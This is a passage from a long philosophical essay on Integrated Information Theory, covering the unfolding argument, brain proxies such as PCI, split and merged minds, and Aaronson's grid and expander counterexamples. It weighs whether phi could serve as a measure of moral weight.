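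*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a smaller example, a recurrent network of four units. Each unit becomes 1 when an odd number of the other three are 1, although noise sometimes flips the result. An experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it two steps later. Unit 1's starting value reaches the reading by three routes, one through each of the other units, while every other unit's starting value reaches it by two. Values that arrive twice cancel, so only unit 1's starting value and the noise affect the reading, which matches that starting value about 57.8 per cent of the time.

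The feedforward alternative is a chain in which each unit copies the previous one correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time. Two copies in a row also give a match about 57.8 per cent of the time, because two errors cancel. The experimenter sees the same statistics from both systems, yet the recurrent network has a phi of 0.28 bits and the chain has 0. The match here holds only at a delay of two steps, so an experimenter who also tested one or three steps could tell the systems apart, whereas a full unfolding matches at every step it covers.

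Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this equivalence to object to IIT in 2019. Scientists judge whether people are conscious of something by what they report or do. A recurrent network and its unfolded duplicate would give the same reports in every experiment, but IIT counts only the recurrent one as conscious. Either the reports are good evidence and IIT is wrong about the duplicate, or they are not and nobody can test the theory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues that the problem arises because the physical process supposed to produce consciousness need not correlate with any particular behaviour.

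The objection also threatens recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback between brain areas. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that this theory can be made compatible with functionalism by treating recurrence as a feature of the algorithm. IIT cannot be made compatible in this way, because it requires recurrence in the physical wiring.

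An unfolded duplicate is usually much larger than the original, and that difference might matter. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, avoid this objection by constructing duplicates whose internal states follow one another in exactly the same pattern as the original's and differ only in their binary labels.

The mutual-copy pair shows how relabelling can change phi. Its units A and B swap values at every step. We can describe the same four states with two new units, X, which is 1 when A and B differ, and Y, which equals A. When A and B swap, X stays the same, and Y changes only if X is 1. A device built from X and Y therefore needs no connection from Y to X. It passes through the same pattern of states as the original pair, but its phi as a pair is 0 instead of 2 ibits. Since X and Y each still depend on their own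 previous value, the new device contains two single-unit subjects under IIT 4.0, while the original contains one subject.

Hanson and Walker propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to systems whose state transitions match in this way, but phi can give them different values. Albantakis and colleagues themselves present three similar networks, which share their outward behaviour and overall internal dynamics but divide into different complexes, and conclude that what a system does is not enough to determine what it is.

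### IIT's reply and the functionalist's answer

Tononi and Boly reply that the unfolding argument is circular, since defining consciousness by behaviour makes systems that behave alike equally conscious by definition. They argue that if consciousness is instead defined by what introspection reveals, its physical basis may depend on internal organisation that behaviour does not show. They also point out that IIT's supporters had already used the equivalence between feedforward and recurrent networks in 2014 to argue that the same function does not guarantee the same experience.

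They would also test the theory on humans first, because each of us knows from our own case that we are conscious. Researchers can check IIT against human brains as people fall asleep, dream and wake, then extend the best explanation to systems whose reports they have less reason to trust. Tononi and Koch accept behaviour as a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms. Tononi and Boly offer a possible reason. In simulations, small artificial creatures evolving in a rich environment tended to develop integrated networks, which fit more functions into the same number of units. Engineers face no such pressure, so behaviour is a poorer guide to whether the machines they build are conscious.

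Functionalists can answer that first-person evidence enters science only through reports and judgements, and the duplicate would produce all of those too. It would insist that it was conscious, describe its experience as unified and write the same papers in support of IIT. Anyone who says its statements are worthless as evidence has to explain why a human's identical statements are not. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Shanahan makes a related argument against IIT's denial that a digitally simulated brain could be conscious. He uses versions of a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's neurons while the person's behaviour stays the same.

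If each of a person's neurons is replaced by a separate device with the same connections, IIT implies that the person's consciousness survives, because the causal structure does. If one shared computer then takes over the work of all those devices, IIT implies that the consciousness disappears, even though the person still says that nothing has changed. A defender of IIT can accept this awkward result, since the theory doesn't claim that people can report every change in their experience. But the defender then has to accept that a person could lose all experience without any effect on what they say about it.

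The unfolding argument does not show that IIT is false. Human experiments can still count against it, for instance if they show that consciousness persists when integration in the brain collapses. But they cannot decide between IIT and a rival theory that agrees with it about ordinary brains but also counts functional duplicates as conscious. A superintelligence that denied moral weight to uploads would have to rely on IIT's axioms and the inference from them to physical structure, because no behavioural test could establish whether the uploads were conscious.

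## How brains score, and where one being ends and another begins

Nobody has calculated phi for a human brain. IIT's supporters infer from the wiring of the cortex, and from brain recordings that serve as proxies, that an awake person has a very high phi. So even an awake adult's score, the one an AI would be surest of, would rest on indirect evidence.

### Why the cortex should score high and the cerebellum low

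The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A score based on neuron count would rank the cerebellum far above the cortex. Yet people who lose most of their cerebellum to a stroke or injury walk unsteadily and slur their speech without reporting any loss of consciousness, whereas widespread damage to the rear of the cortex can affect consciousness directly.

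IIT attributes the difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, and signals pass through them mostly in one direction. Cutting the modules apart would destroy little, so they cannot form a large complex. In the posterior cortex, neurons connect to their neighbours in a grid, and each area also exchanges signals with the areas above and below it in a sensory hierarchy. Any cut through this network severs many two-way connections.

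The theory leaves out much of the front of the brain as well. According to Tononi and Boly, many prefrontal areas consist of modules with only loose connections between them. The boundaries between modules are "fault lines", where a cut does little damage, so adding these areas to the posterior cortex would lower the system phi of the whole. They are therefore left out under the exclusion postulate, even though they may have as many connections as the areas at the back. Loops that run from the cortex through the cerebellum or the basal ganglia and back are also outside the complex, though they can change what a person experiences.

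A person's score would therefore belong mainly to a region at the back of the brain. Someone with severe prefrontal damage could lose the ability to plan or hold a conversation but keep almost all of their phi. Tononi and Boly expect such patients to have rich sensory experiences, but they acknowledge that locating consciousness at the back of the brain remains controversial.

Evidence from the cerebellum gives IIT only modest support. Neurologists knew before the theory existed that people can remain conscious with a missing or badly damaged cerebellum, and rival theories can explain this too. Aaronson used the comparison between the cerebellum and the cortex against Tononi when they disagreed about whether simple grids would be conscious.

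A brain's level of activity does not determine its phi. A silent neuron that could fire still affects which states can come next, so it contributes to phi, whereas a neuron disabled by a drug does not. IIT therefore predicts that a nearly silent cortex could support a vivid experience. Tononi and Boly cite an exploratory study of experienced meditators who reached "pure presence", a state without thoughts or objects. Their brain waves weakened, especially at high frequencies, as one would expect if their neurons were firing less. However, muscle signals can distort such recordings, and few people can reach the state in a laboratory. If the prediction is right, an AI could not determine phi from a scan of brain activity.

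### The perturbational complexity index

The best-known proxy is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how the cortex responds to a magnetic pulse. A coil held against the scalp sends the pulse, which induces a current in the cortex below. Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) record the response as it spreads. A program then turns the recording into a table of zeros and ones showing where and when the cortex responded, and measures how far it can compress the table.

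If the response stays near the coil, the table is almost empty and compresses easily. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the table is repetitive and also compresses easily. A response gets a high PCI only if it is both widespread and varied, which makes the table hard to compress. PCI therefore falls when the brain loses either integration or information.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto and colleagues, 2016) calibrated the index on 150 people who could report their experiences. Some were healthy and others had brain injuries, and the recordings covered wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The study then tested patients who could not report. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight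 but reproducible signs of awareness, 36 (94.7 per cent) scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs.

Those nine patients are the most important result for anyone deciding which beings matter, because doctors relying on behaviour would have missed them. But the patients could not confirm that they were conscious, so the conclusion depends on whether a cut-off calibrated on other people also applies to them.

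The results support the broad idea that consciousness requires integration and information, but they provide much less evidence about phi. Barrett and colleagues point out that PCI and similar measures reflect at most two of IIT's axioms, and that the results arguably also fit a rival, global workspace theory. Researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of phi in small systems of logic gates, but nobody can derive one from the other for a whole brain.

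PCI also cannot serve as a scale of moral weight. It was calibrated to separate conscious people from unconscious ones, and that gives no reason to think that a PCI of 0.6 means twice as much consciousness as 0.3. PCI also cannot distinguish a brain from a simulation of one. An exact simulation on an ordinary computer would produce a simulated EEG with the same PCI, although the computer's phi would be near zero according to IIT.

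### IIT against global workspace theory

Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many processes, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. This conflicts with IIT's emphasis on the back of the brain. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of both theories agreed in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in Nature in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

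The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scans that track blood flow, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

Two of IIT's predictions largely held. Activity in the posterior cortex carried information about what people saw, and some of that activity lasted as long as the image stayed on the screen. The third prediction failed, because the researchers did not find that areas within the posterior cortex stayed synchronised while the image was visible. The results also challenged global workspace theory. The prefrontal cortex carried information about some features of the images but not others, and the burst of activity that the theory predicted when an image disappeared was mostly missing.

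The failed prediction is the one most closely related to integration. A defender of IIT can reply that phi depends on what would happen if someone intervened on the neurons, and that synchrony is only an indirect sign of this. That is fair, but the two successful predictions were just as indirect, so they are also weaker evidence for IIT. Nobody computed phi in this study. All the images were also easy to see, so the experiment tested where the brain holds the contents of consciousness and could not test whether phi separates conscious brains from unconscious ones.

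A smaller experiment tests a claim more specific to IIT, that changing the brain's connections can change experience even if activity stays the same. Researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the parts of the cortex that respond to them. Afterwards, people saw the gap between two other, more distant spots as smaller. Tononi and Boly treat this as an initial test of the prediction. However, they describe the brain activity triggered by the second pair only as "presumably unchanged", and the prediction depends on that assumption.

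### Animals, infants and patients

Under IIT, phi should rise with the number of neurons and connections if other things are equal, but they seldom are, as the cerebellum shows. Elephants, dolphins and whales have larger brains than humans, but whether they have a higher phi depends on how their cortex is wired. An AI that valued beings by phi therefore could not rank species by brain size or neuron count.

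A bee has about 800,000 neurons, packed up to ten times more densely than those in the human cortex and joined in complicated feedback circuits. It can also learn to navigate mazes. Tononi and Koch don't consider this decisive, because people do many complicated things, such as typing, without being aware of each step. They ask whether a central part of the bee's brain is organised more like a cortex or more like a cerebellum. If it resembles a cerebellum, a very capable insect could have almost no phi. Tononi and Boly hope complete wiring diagrams will help. Researchers made the first one for a worm and are now working on animals such as the fruit fly.

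So at present an AI could defend only a rough ranking. Humans and other mammals with a similar cortex would come near the top, in no clear order. Birds, fish and octopuses would have wide ranges of possible scores, because their brains are built differently. A bee's score could be anywhere from near zero to fairly close to a human's.

An infant's score could change quickly. Studies of rodents suggest that early in development, small groups of cortical neurons connect to the sense organs but not yet to one another. A brain at this stage has no large complex, because it lacks integration. Neurons then form many connections, but in a fairly random pattern, so they are not specialised enough for a high phi. Once the brain has refined these connections into an orderly lattice, phi might rise suddenly. Tononi and Boly expect parallel changes in humans if the human brain develops in a similar way,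 but they present this only as guidance. On this account, a few weeks of rewiring could greatly increase a premature baby's moral weight, although its parents might notice no difference.

The ranking of patients would also differ from one based on mental ability. Minimally conscious patients almost always have a PCI in the same range as people who are clearly conscious, so many of them might keep a high score. Drunkenness and dementia might lower phi in people who can still talk. The hardest cases are patients with only a few working islands of cortex. An island with the right wiring could be a small complex, and Tononi and Boly ask whether such a patient might feel nothing but pain, depending on which area survived. If so, a patient with very little phi could still urgently need help.

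### Sleep, anaesthesia and the appeal to the future

Sleep raises a different problem, because phi collapses every night even though people's moral standing does not seem to change. In deep sleep, a shift in brain chemistry makes cortical neurons fall silent for tens or hundreds of milliseconds soon after they become active. Most inputs then lead to the same result, so the brain's state no longer specifies much about its causes and effects. Researchers have seen this by directly stimulating the cortex of epilepsy patients. When the patients were awake, a pulse set off a chain of precisely timed responses. In deep sleep, it produced a slow wave and then silence, and the activity that followed was no longer synchronized with the pulse.

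Tononi and Koch illustrate the collapse with a small simulated network, scored under IIT 3.0. With strong connections, the network is one complex with a phi of 10.56. Adding noise lowers its phi to 3.22. With still more noise, the network breaks into five complexes with a phi of 0.19 each, less than a fiftieth of the original score.

Tononi and Boly accept what this implies for themselves, writing that in dreamless sleep, "as far as I am concerned, I cease to exist". They estimate that people dream for more than two thirds of their sleep, so a sleeper's phi would fall and recover repeatedly during the night. Most general anaesthetics lower PCI, but ketamine can cause vivid dreams, and PCI then stays high. An AI that weighed people by their present phi would therefore treat killing a patient on ketamine as far worse than killing one under an anaesthetic that prevents dreams. Hardly anyone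 would agree, or think it less wrong to kill a sleeping person between dreams than during one.

One could reply that moral standing depends on the capacity for phi. A sleeping man keeps nearly all the connections he had when awake, and a loud noise is enough to restore his phi. But this leaves open how much a brain can need to change and still count as having the capacity. Waking someone is a small change, a drug that ends a coma makes a larger one, and a foetus has to grow most of its brain. The reply needs a limit somewhere in this range, and IIT does not provide one.

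A standard based on capacity may also include too much. Suppose a neuromorphic chip would have a human level of phi if someone switched it on. Switching it on is as small a change as waking a sleeper with an alarm clock, so if capacity is enough, the unused chip already has the standing of a person, and leaving it in its box resembles leaving a patient in a coma. Some people may accept this. Others will probably say that the sleeper is different because he already has a life, but then he matters because of his past, which phi does not measure.

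Another reply is that the sleeper matters because of the experiences he will have tomorrow. The philosopher Don Marquis argued similarly in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989) that killing is wrong chiefly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. Counting future phi explains why a dreamless night differs from a permanent coma, but it also changes everyone else's rank. A newborn with little phi and eighty years to live could outrank a healthy woman of eighty. And a sleeping man who will die of a stroke before he wakes has no future phi to lose, yet it would still seem wrong to kill him an hour before the stroke.

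If an AI values a sleeping person for their future experiences, those experiences also have to belong to that person. According to IIT, an experience is a structure that lasts perhaps 30 milliseconds before the brain replaces it with another. The theory has no rule that makes the person who fell asleep and the person who wakes up the same being. One could add a rule based on having the same brain or the same memories, but the AI would then need a theory of personal identity as well as a way to measure phi. Without such a theory, it might see nothing wrong with painlessly killing the sleeper and creating someone else with an equally good future.

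A simpler answer is that sleepers still have interests. A father in dreamless sleep still wants his children to be safe, in the sense that he cares about it and would say so if someone woke him. His moral standing then stays constant all night. But this answer bases moral standing on desires, one of the rivals to consciousness on Muehlhauser's list.

### Split brains and joined brains

Exclusion does not guarantee that each brain is one possible subject, as assumed so far, because it selects the set of units with the highest system phi, wherever that set's borders are. Albantakis and colleagues describe a recursive search that finds the set with the highest value, removes its units, and repeats with what is left until every unit is in exactly one complex.

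About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the human brain through the corpus callosum. Surgeons have cut these fibres in some patients with severe epilepsy. One hemisphere can usually speak afterwards, and careful experiments can reveal responses from the other hemisphere that the speaking patient is unaware of. Tononi and Koch interpret this as two conscious minds in one skull.

They also make the surprising prediction that, during a gradual cut, a tiny change in the bridge between the hemispheres can turn one subject into two. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the left hemisphere alone has a system phi of 100 and the right has 90. Surgeons slowly weaken the bridge, and the phi of the whole brain falls from 150 to 101. There is still one subject. At 99, the left hemisphere scores higher than the whole brain and becomes a complex. No other complex can then include its units,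 so the right hemisphere forms a second complex, even though the whole brain still scores higher than the right hemisphere does.

Ordinary life might contain milder cases. Tononi and Boly ask what happens when a driver is too absorbed in conversation to pay attention to the road. She may still see the road without noticing it, the road may drop out of her experience, or her consciousness may split into a talking part and a driving part. They leave the question open. If her consciousness does split, an AI counting moral patients would sometimes have to count one driver as two.

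The process also works in reverse. Suppose a cable connects two people's brains and carries more and more signals. At first, the weakest cut through the pair runs across the cable, so the pair has a low phi and there are two subjects. Tononi and Koch say that if the cable became so effective that the pair had a higher phi than either brain, both minds would disappear and a new "Über-mind" would replace them.

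It is hard to say whether this would be a death, a birth or both. Its value may also depend on which of the two measures in IIT 4.0 an AI uses. An AI that counted subjects would record a loss, from two to one. But structure phi can rise so steeply with size that the new mind might have far more consciousness than the two old ones combined. An AI that added up structure phi would then prefer the merger, even if neither person wanted it.

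### Nations and Schwitzgebel's objection

The same rule explains why IIT denies that two people, or the more than 300 million people of the United States, are conscious as a group. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair has some phi, but each brain has far more. The small network that Tononi and Koch use to illustrate the collapse of phi shows the same pattern once it has broken up. Its five parts have a phi of 0.19 each and the whole has 0.03, so only the parts are complexes.

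The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this way of excluding the United States. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he argues that a country has many of the features that lead materialists to attribute consciousness to animals. It takes in information, responds to its surroundings, protects itself and represents its own condition. Its parts are spread out and are themselves conscious, but he thinks a materialist should not deny consciousness to an intelligent alien because its body is equally strange. According to IIT, the United States lacks consciousness because its citizens have more system phi than it does, which has the odd consequence that the same network of connections might be a subject if its parts were less integrated.

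In an earlier blog post, *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, Schwitzgebel (2012) objects that banning minds within minds replaces one set of strange results with another. The ban also requires giving up a principle that many materialists find attractive, that beings with similar behaviour, self-reports, abilities and evolutionary histories should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

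A tightly connected nation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that devices link the brains of millions of citizens, and that the network has a system phi of 99 on the invented scale, while one woman's brain within it has 100. An engineer in another city adds a few links, which raises the network to 101. The signals that reach the woman do not change, and she keeps talking and would still say she is awake if asked. But according to IIT she has stopped being a subject, because the network now has a higher system phi than her brain.

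Someone who examined only her brain could not detect this. IIT calculates a candidate set's phi with everything outside the set held fixed, so her brain would still score 100. An AI that used the theory would also have to search her surroundings, because even a perfectly accurate measurement of her brain would not establish that there was still a person to protect.

IIT's supporters can answer, as they do to the unfolding argument, that behaviour is not the test of consciousness. They can also say that the case is remote, because connections within a brain are far more effective than speech or any existing network, so the last few links could only matter after enormous rebuilding. The case is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but the result is still strange, and a superintelligence might be able to build such a network.

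A related criticism is that exclusion contradicts intrinsicality. If a system is conscious from its own point of view, matter outside it should not determine whether it is conscious. Barrett and colleagues, who attribute this argument to Mørch, reply that intrinsicality only makes consciousness independent of any outside observer's point of view, so outside matter may still affect it. This reply removes the contradiction, but it is still just as hard to accept that an engineer in another city could end the woman's consciousness.

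The main positive argument for exclusion is that it prevents double counting. Tononi and Koch argue that if the same neurons produced one experience as part of a small set and another as part of a larger set, the theory would count their causal power twice. A cortex of 16 billion neurons contains 16 billion sets that leave out exactly one neuron, and nearly all would be almost as integrated as the whole. If every such set were a subject, each human head would contain billions of moral patients with nearly the same pains and pleasures.

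*Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* proposes modifying exclusion rather than abolishing it, to try to reconcile IIT with the view that consciousness is part of the inner nature of matter. An AI could also allow subjects to overlap and count their shared experiences only once. The woman in the network would then keep her moral standing alongside the nation. But the AI would need a way to tell which experiences overlapping subjects share, and phi alone does not provide one.

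## Why simple grids and expander graphs can outscore brains

In May 2014, Aaronson argued that phi can be enormous in systems that only mix numbers together. He accepted that a large phi might be one of many necessary conditions for consciousness, and a decent rule of thumb for finding the conscious parts of a brain, but he denied that it is sufficient. A superintelligence that valued beings by phi would treat anything with a high score as a moral patient, so it would need a large phi to be sufficient for consciousness.

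### Mixing numbers with a matrix

Aaronson's system has n units, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime much larger than n. Sums wrap around at p, as hours do at 12. At each step, every unit replaces its value with a weighted sum of all the old values. The weights come from a Vandermonde matrix, in which unit i uses the weights 1, i, i², i³ and so on. Unit i's new value is therefore a polynomial evaluated at i, with the old values as its coefficients. Reed-Solomon codes, which protect the data on CDs and DVDs, use the same operation to spread each piece of data over many numbers, so a player can recover it when a scratch destroys some of them.

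The information spreads as thoroughly as possible. Suppose part A has three units and part B has five, and we run one step with B's values fixed and A's chosen at random. If p is large enough, every submatrix of the Vandermonde matrix has full rank, so any three of B's new values determine all three of A's old ones. B therefore receives all of A's information, which is 3 log₂ p bits. With the roles reversed, A also receives 3 log₂ p bits from B, the most that three units can hold. For any partition, the information in each direction is the number of units in the smaller part times log₂ p.

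Being able to run a system backwards doesn't guarantee a high phi. If each unit only copies itself, the system's present state determines its past exactly, but phi is 0. Aaronson notes that random weights would almost always work in place of the Vandermonde matrix if p were large enough.

Every partition loses 2 log₂ p bits of information per unit of the smaller part, counting both directions, so all the partitions tie, as they did in the four-unit exclusive-or ring. Phi could be 2 log₂ p if one splits off a single unit, or as much as n log₂ p if one splits the system in half.

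To break the tie, Aaronson kept only the first n/2 rows of the matrix and used each row twice, so that the units come in pairs with identical new values. Now split the system in half without separating any pair. Each half has only n/4 different new values, so it receives (n/4) log₂ p bits from the other half. The total is (n/2) log₂ p, or log₂ p per unit of the smaller part, and every other kind of partition costs more per unit. This gives

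Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

The whole system can hold n log₂ p bits, so phi is half of its information content.

A version with four units and p = 5 is small enough to check by hand. Units 1 and 2 both take the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, while units 3 and 4 both take x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ (the last weight is 8, which wraps around to 3). Separating units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4 loses 2 log₂ 5, or about 4.6 bits, which is 2.3 bits per unit. Each of the other six partitions loses 4.6 bits per unit. The first partition loses the least per unit, so phi is its total loss of 4.6 bits, half of the 9.3 bits that the four units can hold.

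If p is a prime of k bits, log₂ p is about k and phi is about nk/2. Aaronson suggested n = 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, and said that phi would then exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. Since p must be larger than n, k is at least 47, and phi is more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. If we describe each of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex as firing or not firing, the cortex would score at most 16 billion bits, because simplified phi cannot exceed the number of bits in the description. Even with 10,000 bits for each neuron, the cortex would score lower than the matrix.

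Under the current theory, someone would have to build a circuit whose physical parts depend on one another as the matrix describes. Running this calculation as a program on an ordinary computer would not be enough.

### Gates with only a few wires

Aaronson pointed out that global mixing does not require many wires per gate. He was answering his own objection that such a circuit looks impractical, because every unit reads all n values, whereas a real logic gate connects directly to only a few others. In a low-density parity-check code, another error-correcting code, each check is the XOR of a few bits, but the checks overlap so that every large set of outputs depends heavily on every large set of inputs. These codes also work directly on bits, so the units need not hold large numbers.

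More generally, one can wire the gates as an expander graph. The graph shows the n gates twice, on the left with their old values and on the right with their new ones, with a line wherever an old value feeds a new one. It is an expander if any k gates on the left feed at least (1 + ε)k gates on the right, up to n, where ε is a fixed number above zero. With ε = 0.1, any 1,000 gates feed at least 1,100. At most 1,000 of those can belong to the original group, so at least 100 gates outside it receive its signals. The number of outside gates affected grows in proportion to the group, so cutting off any large group means cutting many connections.

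Three wires per gate are enough to make an expander graph, and they can be placed at random or by an explicit algebraic construction. One reader objected that an expander could be programmed to compute almost anything, depending on the gates at its nodes. Aaronson replied that he meant a fixed, simple choice of gates, such as an XOR gate at every node.

Aaronson did not prove that such a circuit has a large phi. A proof would have to show that the partition that is weakest per unit divides the circuit roughly evenly, because a partition that splits off only a few gates gives a low phi even if the rest of the circuit mixes thoroughly. He wrote that one would need to "muck around a bit" to build a provable example, but he felt safe asserting that it could be done.

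Computer scientists had already learned that integration doesn't require large networks. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that functions that mix their inputs very thoroughly need comparatively large circuits. He later refuted this by discovering superconcentrators, highly connected networks whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

Another objection is that Aaronson's systems take an input, produce an output and stop, so they would score zero under IIT 3.0 and 4.0. He proposes feeding the output back in as the next input, and expects the integrated information to stay the same. In an expander, each gate's new value becomes its starting value for the next step. A signal from any gate then reaches more gates at every step until it reaches them all, so the circuit passes the test of two-way connection.

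### How phi grows with the number of gates

Tononi replied to the post with a simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates. Aaronson's response, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, compares how phi grows in a line, a grid and an expander. The growth rates follow from counting the connections that cross the weakest cut.

Cutting a line of gates at its midpoint severs only a connection or two, so it destroys a few bits at most, however long the line is. Cutting a square grid of n gates down the middle severs the connections in each of its √n rows, so phi grows in proportion to √n. In an expander, any balanced cut severs a number of connections proportional to n.

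Suppose a human brain has a simplified phi of B = 1 billion bits, though nobody has measured B. Leaving out constant factors, a grid needs about B² gates to match the brain, and an expander needs about B.

| Wiring | Phi grows as | Gates needed for B = 10⁹ (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Line | a constant | no number is enough |
| Square grid | √n | about 10¹⁸ |
| Expander | n | about 10⁹ |

If each gate occupied a square micrometre, a grid of 10¹⁸ gates would be a square one kilometre wide, made entirely of copies of one gate. The required size depends heavily on B. If the cortex were itself a flat grid of 16 billion two-state neurons with no long-range connections, its phi would be only about 126,000 bits, and a grid of 16 billion gates would match it. The real cortex also has connections between areas, which should raise its score, but nobody knows by how much.

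A grid of a million XOR gates integrates only about 1,000 of the million bits it holds, and this fraction shrinks toward zero as the grid grows. But an AI that ranks beings by phi would use total phi, which has no upper limit. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, asks whether a large enough grid would be to humans as humans are to bacteria.

### Whether the result survives in IIT 3.0 and 4.0

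These growth rates are calculated with the early formula. Tononi pointed out that Aaronson had not used IIT 3.0, then the latest version, but his reply did not depend on this. Direct calculation cannot settle how large grids score under later versions, because exact computation is feasible only for systems of up to about a dozen units.

The available calculations cover very small networks. For three XOR gates, *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) gives an IIT 3.0 phi of 1.875 or 4.125, depending on the state, with an average of 3. A network with one OR, one AND and one XOR gate averages 0.946. XOR gates score higher because changing any single input changes the output, whereas an OR gate with one input already on stays on whatever the other inputs are.

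*Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (Haun and Tononi, 2019) analyses a line of eight units, each connected to itself and its immediate neighbours. Unlike an XOR gate, each unit switched on with a probability that rose with its input. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 had irreducible causes and effects of their own and therefore counted as distinctions. These distinctions had 7,976 relations between pairs and more than 870,000 among triples.

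Haun and Tononi left out phi because they wanted to explain the quality of spatial experience, not its amount. They illustrated a two-dimensional grid but did not work out its full structure. A randomly wired network of the same size had even more distinctions, 153, but they did not overlap in the orderly way that Haun and Tononi associate with the feeling of space. *Of maps and grids* likewise uses small networks to explain why space feels extended. Neither paper shows how much consciousness a large grid would have.

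In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) showed that a system's maximum possible structure phi grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. They conjecture that densely connected lattices come closest to this maximum. The sum over relations is largest when distinctions of the same size have equal values, which is likely in a regular grid and impossible with random wiring. If the conjecture is right, randomly wired expanders lose the advantage they had under simplified phi.

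An upper limit does not show that any actual system scores highly. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, gives what he believes is the first proof that one does. His system is a ring of N gates, each of which takes the XOR of itself and its next two neighbours. N must be at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, so that every state of the ring has exactly one possible predecessor. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, verified both main results against a formal version of IIT 4.0:

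- The whole ring is a complex in every state. Its system phi is at least 4, and every smaller set of its gates scores below 4.
- With every gate on, the ring's structure phi is at least 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2⁻ᴺ ÷ 2N − 1, where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down.

For 20 gates, the second result gives more than 26 million ibits, and for 40 gates, about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. The true values are probably far higher, since Mayeux used deliberately crude estimates.

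Mayeux's inequalities imply that the ring's system phi in IIT 4.0 stays below 8 however many gates it has, which agrees with the constant Aaronson gives for a line. But the ring's structure phi, the theory's measure of how much consciousness a system has, grows without limit. An AI that used structure phi could therefore give a very high score to a one-dimensional arrangement that would score low on simplified phi.

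This does not mean that a practical ring would outscore a brain. Only unbroken arcs of gates turned out to be distinctions, and a ring of N gates has only about N² of them, so its structure phi grows more slowly than the doubly exponential rate Mayeux had expected. A flat grid could have far more distinctions, because according to Haun and Tononi, every connected patch of their two-dimensional grid specifies one, and the number of connected patches grows exponentially with the number of units. If the same is true of a grid of XOR gates and of the cortex, both scores would grow doubly exponentially. A ring would then need an impossible number of gates to match a brain, whereas a grid might need roughly as many gates as the brain's complex has units. This is an extrapolation that nobody has proved for either the grid of XOR gates or the cortex.

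An upper limit on system phi is easier to find for a perfect square grid. Cutting the signals from one half to the other randomises only the √n gates along the border, so the grid's system phi can be at most about 4√n. This limit is consistent with Aaronson's growth rate, but proving that the grid reaches a value of that order would require checking every other cut.

Aaronson's matrices also score differently under IIT 4.0. Repeating the rows gave simplified phi a definite value, but it makes system phi shrink almost to zero as n grows. This happens because each state that the system can reach now has p^(n/2) possible predecessors, and the formula multiplies the cause side by the probability of one particular predecessor. That probability is already only 1/25 in the four-unit example.

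The original Vandermonde matrix has no such problem, because each state has one predecessor. If we extend the formula to units with p states, a cut that blocks all inputs to one unit ties with a cut that blocks the inputs to every unit. IIT 4.0 breaks ties by taking the larger loss, so system phi is n log₂ p, the system's entire information content. Aaronson's repair is therefore unnecessary, and his original system scores twice as high as the repaired version did under the early formula.

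### Noise and wiring in a physical device

These results assume gates that never make mistakes. In IIT 4.0, phi includes the probability of the predicted next state as a factor. If each of n gates errs independently with probability e, that factor is (1 − e)ⁿ. A grid of a million gates that each err once in a million steps keeps about 37 per cent of its system phi. If each gate errs once in 100,000 steps, the factor is about 0.00005, which lowers the cap from 4√n, or 4,000 ibits for a perfect grid of this size, to less than 0.2 ibits.

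At that point, smaller patches would score higher than the whole grid, and the grid would split into many separate complexes. This fits Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's expectation that very noisy systems divide into small complexes with low phi. Beyond about 1/e gates, adding more would no longer raise the score, so a working complex of 10¹⁸ gates would need an error rate of about one in 10¹⁸ or lower.

The same arithmetic is a problem for brains, because neurons are much less reliable than logic gates. IIT's supporters can reply that the right units may be groups of neurons, which average out the noise. But an engineer could also build each gate from several copies and use the majority output. Whether each set of copies would count as a single unit depends on the theory's rules about grain, and nobody has worked this out for a large grid.

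The 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues gives deterministic systems, including those built from perfect gates, a system phi of zero. Mayeux's ring is then no longer a complex, and the original Vandermonde system drops from n log₂ p to zero. A little noise makes their system phi positive again, but pure noise returns it to zero. For a long ring, the revised system phi reaches at most about 2 ibits, and only if, on most steps, at least one gate in the ring makes a mistake. Whether the whole ring would still outscore its parts under those conditions is unproved. An auditor could therefore find that the same 40 gates have either an astronomical amount of consciousness or none, depending on whether the AI used the 2023 or 2025 formula.

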